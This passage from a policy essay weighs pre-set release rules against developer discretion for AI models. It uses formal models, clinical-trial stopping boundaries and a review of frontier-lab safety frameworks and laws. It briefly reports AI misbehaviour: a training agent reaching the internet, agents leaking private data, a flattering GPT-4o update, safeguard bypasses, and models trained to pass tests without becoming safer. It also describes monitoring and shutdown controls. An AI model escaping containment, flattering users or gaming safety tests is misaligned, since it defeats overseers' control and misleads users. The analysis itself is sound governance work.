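None of this gives a developer a reason to bind itself. The planner in Fisher's model will use new information well when it arrives, so a rule that fixed the later decision in advance could only make that decision worse.

The same is true of the model in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023). A regulator can block an activity, such as a merger, or allow it, observe its effects and undo it at a cost. If companies would otherwise go ahead, the regulator should block the activity beforehand only if its expected effect is harmful and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount. When undoing it costs little, the regulator can allow an activity that it expects to be slightly harmful on average, because it can keep the activity if it turns out well and reverse it if not.

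This supports staged release for hosted models and caution about open weights, but in the formal model the regulator's judgment never gets worse. The main commitment that Ottaviani and Wickelgren study is a promise not to reverse an approval. This promise can encourage companies to attempt worthwhile projects that they would otherwise drop for fear of a later reversal. A commitment can therefore be less cautious than letting the regulator decide later.

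The case for a pre-set rule depends on developers having a reason to distrust their own later judgment, and go fever gives them one. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies people who expect both to learn something useful and to face temptation when they decide how much to save. Freedom to choose later lets them use what they learn, but it also lets them give in to temptation. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings.

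Household saving is very different from AI release decisions, so the result may not carry over. Still, it suggests that a useful rule would set a minimum condition and leave people free to be more careful. A rule that fixes the whole decision in advance may protect a developer from temptation, but it also removes the freedom to act on new information, and with it the option value that made waiting worthwhile.

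### Putting numbers on a rule

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. It compares a developer that follows a pre-set rule with one that decides under pressure:

*V* = *u*(*p* − *q*)(1 − *r*)*H* − (1 − *u*)*fC*

- *V* is the value of the rule.
- *u* is the chance that the model is unsafe.
- *p* is the chance that a developer deciding under pressure releases an unsafe model, and *q* is the chance that a developer following the rule does.
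- *r* is the share of the harm that withdrawal prevents.
- *H* is the harm an unsafe model would do if nobody withdrew it.
- *f* is the extra chance that the rule blocks a safe model.
- *C* is the cost of blocking a safe model, including what the developer would have learned from its use.

The left-hand part is the harm the rule avoids, and the right-hand part is the loss it causes through needless delay. Suppose *u* = 0.1, *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2, *H* = 100, *f* = 0.05 and *C* = 10. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer.

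If withdrawal prevents none of the harm, as with a launch, the rule is worth 2.55, because it avoids an expected harm of 3 but causes a loss of 0.45. The rule's value falls as withdrawal prevents more of the harm, and reaches zero at 85 percent. At 90 percent the rule is worth −0.15, so the developer would do slightly better without it. With these numbers, supporters of staged release are right that reversibility can defeat the argument for a rule.

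The formula also shows that an irreversible release can call for caution without justifying a pre-set rule. If people under pressure judge unsafe models as well as the rule does, *p* equals *q* and the rule is worth −0.45, even if nobody can undo the release. Irreversibility increases a rule's value only if the rule improves on the judgment it replaces.

A rule's value depends as much on how severe the harm is as on how reversible the decision is. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100 and withdrawal prevented 90 percent of it, 100 would remain, and a rule would again be worth 2.55. Easy withdrawal alone therefore doesn't show that a developer needs no rule, because the remaining harm may be large.

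### Having the power to withdraw and using it

Withdrawal depends on the developer as well as the technology, which a single figure for *r* obscures. If the developer has a 95 percent chance of noticing a problem in time and a chance *w* of then withdrawing the model, and withdrawal averts 95 percent of the harm, then *r* is 0.95 × *w* × 0.95, or about 0.9*w*.

The value of a pre-set rule depends on *w*, which is how often a developer withdraws a model when it should. If two developers host their models and can end access equally quickly, the rule is worth about −0.16 for one with a *w* of 1 and about 1.20 for one with a *w* of 0.5. The rule stops being worthwhile only when *w* is above about 0.94, so reversibility defeats the argument for the rule only if the developer almost always withdraws models when it should. The record is mixed, since OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update without an order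 but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after receiving one.

The example with *w* at 1 is a little odd, because it describes a developer that releases half of its unsafe models under pressure but never hesitates to withdraw one. Revenue and competition encourage release, but they also discourage withdrawal. But the developer has better evidence after release, and an actual injury is harder to dismiss than a tester's concern. It seems reasonable to expect better, though not perfect, judgment about withdrawal than about release.

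Even a regulator with good judgment leaves some harmful activities in place. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator reverses an approval only if the future harm exceeds the cost of undoing it. Suppose an AI model does 4 units of net harm a month and will remain in use for four more months, while withdrawing it would cost 20 units. The developer would regret the release, but withdrawing the model would cost more than the 16 units of harm this would prevent.

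Companies can also make withdrawal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which began connecting its platform to WhatsApp's after buying the company, making a later breakup more expensive. An AI developer could unintentionally do something similar by encouraging customers to build their work around a model. Its *w* would then be highest on the day of release and fall over time.

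*Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), concludes that regulators who require approval before an activity begins should grant it fairly readily. In their model, people keep learning after adoption and withdraw the activity once enough bad news has accumulated. This advice is good if a developer responds to bad news, but risky if the developer keeps finding reasons to discount that news.

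### Publishing now or hosting first

Option value matters most for the decision to publish a model's weights. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a developer gains 10 by publishing a safe model and loses 100 by publishing a dangerous one. Hosting the model first reveals which it is, but if the model is safe, the delay reduces the gain from 10 to 8. If the model proves dangerous, the developer doesn't publish it and the payoff is 0.

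Let *d* be the chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 10(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, and hosting first has an expected value of 8(1 − *d*). Hosting first is better when 100*d* is greater than 2(1 − *d*), which means *d* is above about 2 percent. Below that, the developer should publish immediately, even though it can never take the model back.

The table gives the results of several policies when the chance of danger is 5 percent.

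| What the developer does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never publishes | 0 |
| Publishes now | 4.5 |
| Hosts first, then publishes only if the model proves safe | 7.6 |
| Hosts first, then publishes on a fixed date whatever it learns | 2.6 |
| Hosts first, but still publishes half of the models that prove dangerous | 5.1 |

A developer that considers only publishing now or never would publish now, since that is worth 4.5 and never publishing is worth 0. It would overlook hosting first, which is worth 3.1 more than publishing now, and this difference is the option value.

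Both rigid rules in the table do badly. A permanent ban gives up all the benefits of a model that is probably safe. A fixed publication date is worse than publishing immediately, because the developer loses time and then ignores what it learned. A developer that announces its date before testing ends, as Mistral did with Large 4, risks this result.

In the last row, the developer has go fever and ignores half of the bad results, so hosting first is worth only 0.6 more than publishing immediately. A rule against publishing any model that proves dangerous would recover the lost 2.5. This rule preserves option value because it depends on what the developer learns, and it helps only because the developer would otherwise ignore some of the bad results.

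Hosting is unlikely to reveal every dangerous model. If it revealed only half of them, a developer with perfect judgment would do no better than the developer in the last row, and hosting first would beat publishing immediately only if the chance of danger were above 4 percent. If hosting revealed only a tenth of them, it would never be the best choice. The developer should then publish immediately if the chance of danger is below about 9 percent, and not publish at all if it is higher.

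The value of a hosted period therefore depends on what the developer does during it. Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Public use over that period may expose common faults but, like Mistral's public preview, would reveal little about what an attacker could do with the weights.

The example also leaves out any benefits of hosted access itself, which understates the case for hosting first. But it leaves out any harm people do through the hosted model while the developer is still learning, which would weaken that case.

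### The risk over many releases

A small risk can become a large one when a developer takes it repeatedly. Suppose each release has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible failure. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such failure over 20 releases is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A developer that released a model every month would reach 20 releases in less than two years.

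One way to arrive at a 1 percent risk per release is to use the earlier numbers. One model in ten is unsafe, and a developer deciding under pressure releases half of those, so it releases an unsafe model 5 percent of the time. If one in five of these failures is irrecoverable, the risk per release is 1 percent. Following the rule would reduce that risk to 0.4 percent, and the risk over 20 releases to about 8 percent. The rule lowers the risk of any one release by only 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss when a launch is at stake.

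An average figure for reversibility can hide the risk of an irrecoverable failure. If withdrawal prevents 90 percent of harm, it might prevent most of the harm from every failure, or all the harm from nine failures and none from the tenth. The formula treats these cases alike, but an irrecoverable tenth failure could also end the benefits of every later release. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) accordingly recommends paying for the option to prevent irreversible harms later, and taking a separate set of precautions against catastrophes.

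The 18 percent figure depends heavily on the models failing independently. In the extreme case where all 20 models share any fault, so that either all fail or none does, the total risk is only 1 percent. But the risk per release may rise if each model is more capable than the last.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations ignore rivals, but withholding a model can prevent less harm if rivals release theirs. Commey argues that withholding delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. Skilled attackers may steal weights, distill a hosted model or use a foreign one, while a small organization trying to defend itself may have none of these options. In Commey's model, restriction gives skilled attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

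The developer may still be right not to publish, because publication also helps less skilled attackers who would have found no substitute. Commey compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy is best under some of them. Controlled access is best in 18 percent of the combinations, but that share falls to 8 percent when the ranges of the assumptions are narrowed and rises to 32 percent when they are widened. The value of a pre-set rule is also sensitive to assumptions, since fairly small changes in the numbers switch it between positive and negative.

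Rivals also affect how useful it is to wait. Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders early access to a model helps them, but they assume that attackers remain a generation behind in the meantime. Commey gives an example in which attackers find substitutes in three months on average, while defenders take two years to deploy protection. Even with a year of exclusive access, a given defender would then have only about an 11 percent chance of being protected before attackers catch up.

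The formula also treats the rule's errors as independent of the errors people make under pressure. But the same staff may write the rule, design the tests and judge the results, and they could miss the same danger each time. The rule would then do much better than judgment on familiar faults, for which *q* is well below *p*, but no better on the fault that matters most. NASA's calculated limit for O-ring damage had this weakness.

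Developers may also game a rule or drop it. A team can train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer, which raises *q* even though the rule appears unchanged. Commey assumes that a developer keeps to the release policy it announces, as do Landolt and colleagues, but go fever puts that assumption in doubt. Suppose the developer waives the rule in half of the cases where it would have stopped an unsafe release, but still obeys it when it blocks a safe one. If withdrawal is impossible, the rule's value falls from 2.55 to 1.05. If the developer waives it in every such case, the value falls to −0.45, because the rule prevents no harm and still causes needless delays.

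## Where pre-set rules fit in a staged release

A staged release has several places for a pre-set rule, while a launch has one obvious place, the decision to light the engines. A developer could set one test before release, test again before each expansion of access, decide in advance what would force it to withdraw a model, or keep strict rules only for steps it can't reverse. Existing company and government rules combine these designs, but often don't cover every step.

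### One test before release

The simplest design is a single decision for or against release. A diagram in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) shows engineers assessing and reducing a trained model's risks until they reach this decision. The diagram ends there, but the text recommends continuing this work once the product is on the market.

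A single test guards against faults that developers already know how to look for. It also settles in advance whether such a fault is serious enough to stop a release, a question Thiokol and NASA had to argue about the night before the Challenger launch. The test delays the release somewhat, and it can't catch faults that appear only in use.

A rule that applies only to new models is also easy to evade, because a developer can call the next model an update. This can happen without bad faith. The change that made GPT-4o flatter its users was an update to a model that had been public for almost a year. OpenAI tested the update, but a rule limited to new models would not have required that. Labels such as "preview" and "internal tool" can have the same effect. A rule is harder to avoid if it depends on what has changed, such as the model's parameters, tools or safeguards, rather than on what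 the company calls the result.

### A test before each widening of access

A developer can instead require a new decision at every stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, adds that OpenAI wants stronger evidence of a model's good behavior throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases.

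This design guards against faults that emerge only when more people use a model or when it gains access to more systems. But it requires repeated testing, which can make each test worse. Anthropic originally reassessed its models every three months. It extended the interval to six months in 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

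Developers can evade a rule based on the size of each step by taking smaller steps. If the rule requires a review whenever a single step increases the number of users tenfold, a developer that doubles access each time never needs a review, even though it has 128 times as many users after seven steps. Measuring the change since the last review, instead of since the last step, fixes this.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. A long series of small improvements would eventually meet that condition, though Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Its more precise 2024 policy required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements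 made after the initial training. The six-month limit would have triggered a reassessment even if nobody thought any of those improvements mattered.

### How clinical trials handle repeated looks

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive, a problem medical researchers have dealt with for decades. They often examine a clinical trial's results several times before the trial is complete. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between two treatments when there is none. If they apply that standard at each of five equally spaced looks and stop at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 14 percent.

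Researchers therefore fix stopping boundaries before the trial begins. One common method, named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, makes early stopping very difficult. At the first of five looks at the data, researchers stop only for a difference so large that chance alone would produce it in about one in 200,000 trials. By the last look, the threshold is a difference that chance would produce in about 4 percent of trials. Across all five looks, the chance of finding a difference where none exists stays at 5 percent.

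An independent committee usually applies the boundaries to interim results that the company and investigators do not see. In 2002, the committee monitoring the Women's Health Initiative recommended ending a large American trial of combined hormone therapy because breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary set for harm. The trial stopped about three years early.

An AI developer that tests a model, makes a small change and tests again gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing a safety test, and the changes between tests don't fix the fault. If the results are independent, the model has about a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. To keep the total near 5 percent, the developer would need a test that such a model passes only 1 percent of the time. A rule that sets the passing score but not the number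 of attempts is therefore much weaker than the error rate of a single test suggests.

The comparison with clinical trials has limits. A clinical trial measures an outcome chosen beforehand, while a developer may not know which harm to measure. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update measured approval, and a strict boundary on the wrong measure would not have helped. Some harms are also too rare and severe for a developer to wait for a statistically convincing number of cases.

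Trials also leave room for discretion. The committee normally advises the trial's sponsor, and its members can depart from the boundaries if they see something unexpected. But trials give that discretion to people with no stake in the result, which AI companies mostly don't do. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders makes recommendations that top management can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

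### A trigger that forces withdrawal

A withdrawal trigger specifies in advance what evidence will lead a developer to end access to a model. Developers may be reluctant to interrupt a product that people are paying for, so setting a trigger makes them more likely to withdraw a model when they should.

OpenAI has built triggers of this kind for research. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). IT之家 reports that OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The company built this control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own. After an agent in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models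 for 11 days.

False alarms do much more harm after release, because stopping a training run inconveniences researchers while stopping a public model can disrupt hospitals. If a developer checked a public model once a day, and each check had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an automatic trigger would withdraw a good model three or four times a year. Developers would need boundaries that allow for repeated checks, like those used in trials. Monitoring also takes computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

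A developer can evade a trigger by not looking for the evidence, by classing an alert as less severe than it is, or by patching only the reported example and declaring the fault fixed. An agreed measure of severity would make these evasions easier to spot.

Anthropic has proposed such a measure for bypasses of a model's safeguards, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic would score each bypass on four criteria:

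- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would score low on capability gain. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument that day, but Anthropic did not report its comparison with weaker models until after the order.

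The scale doesn't yet trigger withdrawal. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it doesn't promise to end access. Its example of that class is a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then a trigger would be too late to prevent much of the harm. Anthropic also hasn't settled how to combine the four scores, which matters because a technique known only to one skilled attacker would score low on discoverability, yet might do more damage than a well-known one that defenders are watching for.

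To turn the scale into a trigger, a developer would have to set the score at which access ends and assign the scoring to someone who isn't responsible for the product's revenue. It would also need a deadline, after which access ends unless someone has shown that the bypass is less serious than it seemed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts works this way for internal activity. A longer deadline might suit public models, since wrongly withdrawing one affects far more people than wrongly stopping internal activity.

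### A strict gate only at irreversible steps

The last design keeps a firm rule for steps that a developer can't reverse and leaves all other decisions to the developer. It guards against permanent mistakes and adds little burden elsewhere, because developers can still update and withdraw hosted models as they see fit.

Tse and colleagues started from a risk framework that assumed developers could restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release, and looked for the parts that fail once the weights are public. They conclude that tests before an open release should trigger precautions at a lower level of danger than tests before a hosted release, because hosting reduces some of the risk and an open release has no equivalent protection.

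The difficulty is deciding which steps are irreversible. Publishing weights clearly is, but a hosted model can also do permanent harm, as when OpenAI's agents disclosed private data during a test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies harms instead of steps. Under it, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, the resulting harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rule based on harm can cover hosted models, but someone has to predict the harm to apply it, while anyone can check whether a company has published weights.

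A developer could evade a gate on publication by calling a download "research access", the arrangement under which Stable Diffusion leaked. It could also publish a smaller model trained on the outputs of the one it is withholding. A less obvious way is to announce a publication date and promise customers the weights while tests are still running, which would make it harder to withhold the weights if the model failed.

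### What the current texts require

Anthropic's policy used to be the clearest example of a pre-set rule. Many readers took it as a promise to stop training or releasing models if the company couldn't keep their risks acceptable. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones.

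Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model if it has a significant lead or if all relevant competitors already have strong safety measures. A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In other cases, Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to. It does commit to maintaining its current protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Most of its other obligations are to report, including publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

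The policy also has no category for cyberattacks, so it isn't surprising that it did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's framework has firmer conditions. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. As the pause over Astra showed, this rule doesn't settle when development can resume. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, similarly argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

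Internal deployment gets more attention than it once did. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. It does not require them if the model reaches High only in biology. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, so the model may be in use before the analysis appears. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

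These provisions still might not cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity test. A company could reasonably argue that a test is not a deployment. OpenAI's November policy partly addresses this by setting rules for research as well.

Relabeling matters most when developers *widen access or update models*. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning, makes the earlier assessment inapplicable. It also covers updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, but OpenAI would have to test an update to discover such a gain. Google DeepMind reviews models that reach its thresholds before making them generally available. Anthropic's policy has no separate gate for opening a model to more people.

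SB 53 requires a public report before or at the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial and must explain their criteria in their published frameworks. A developer could choose lenient criteria, but outsiders could then hold it to them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists staged access among the safeguards a developer might use. Its examples include starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results come in. Signatories must also update their risk reports when changes to a model undermine the reasons they gave for considering it safe.

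Pre-set rules are weakest on *withdrawal*. The EU Code goes furthest. Signatories that find a model's risks unacceptable must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it, but the developer sets the criteria for what is acceptable. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but it doesn't require them to withdraw the model. Anthropic's policy contains no withdrawal trigger, and OpenAI's 35-second stop applies to research.

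Pre-set rules give open weights little special treatment, even though publishing them can't be undone. OpenAI's framework counts publishing weights as a change that may need a new assessment, and the EU Code mentions withholding them at first as one form of staged access. SB 53 requires the same report whether a developer hosts a model or publishes it. Anthropic's policy has no rule on publishing weights, which matters little in practice while the company only hosts its models.

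SB 53 adds some force to the companies' own rules. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish under the law, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But not every promise in a company's voluntary policy becomes a legal duty. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the California law and the EU Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A company can also change its SB 53 framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

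### The case for discretion

People who distrust pre-set rules can point to how soon companies revise them. Anthropic revised version 3 of its policy four times in less than five months. Two of the revisions changed how it defines the threshold for automated AI research, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize." OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

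Fixed tests also become outdated. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because they might miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold required. It asked instead for an argument that a model was safely below the threshold. This approach was more flexible but became harder to apply as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that showing a model had not reached one of its AI research thresholds now required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

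Strict rules can also discourage honest measurement. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. This objection is serious because a rule that depends on a measurement is of little use if it corrupts the measurement. However, it applies mainly when the people who would be hurt by a bad result also decide what the result is. Stopping rules in clinical trials are also very expensive to follow, and trial organizers deal with the problem by giving the interim results to someone else.

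The remaining objection is that a rule does little to bind a developer who can rewrite it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed the company to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The revision also replaced the earlier limit of "medium" risk after safeguards. The allowance for rivals matters more, because it lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's rule. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic could also always revise its policy, and accepts that the company bears responsibility for the impression that it had bound itself.

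Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they think the promise had some value because a company that visibly broke it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A rule can therefore influence a decision without binding it, as long as breaking the rule would embarrass the company.

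Rules do have to change, and a standard from clinical trials helps tell a legitimate change from an evasion. Researchers may amend a trial's plan, but an amendment is much more credible if they make it before seeing the results. Anthropic's rewrite is ambiguous by this standard. On 24 February, it removed the AI research threshold and the accompanying safety argument, two weeks after Anthropic had said the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out. That looks like moving a limit as a model approaches it. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, so the company didn't invent it in response to that result.

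A developer could avoid the ambiguity by applying looser rules only to models it has not yet begun to test, while applying stricter rules immediately. It could then correct a badly chosen threshold for the next model without lowering it for the one awaiting release. However, an outdated rule might delay a safe model for some weeks. Anthropic's current procedure requires its board to approve a change in consultation with a trust that helps oversee the company, and requires the company to publish the change by the day it takes effect. These steps make a hasty waiver like Mulloy's harder, but they would still allow Anthropic to loosen a rule and release a model under it on the same day.
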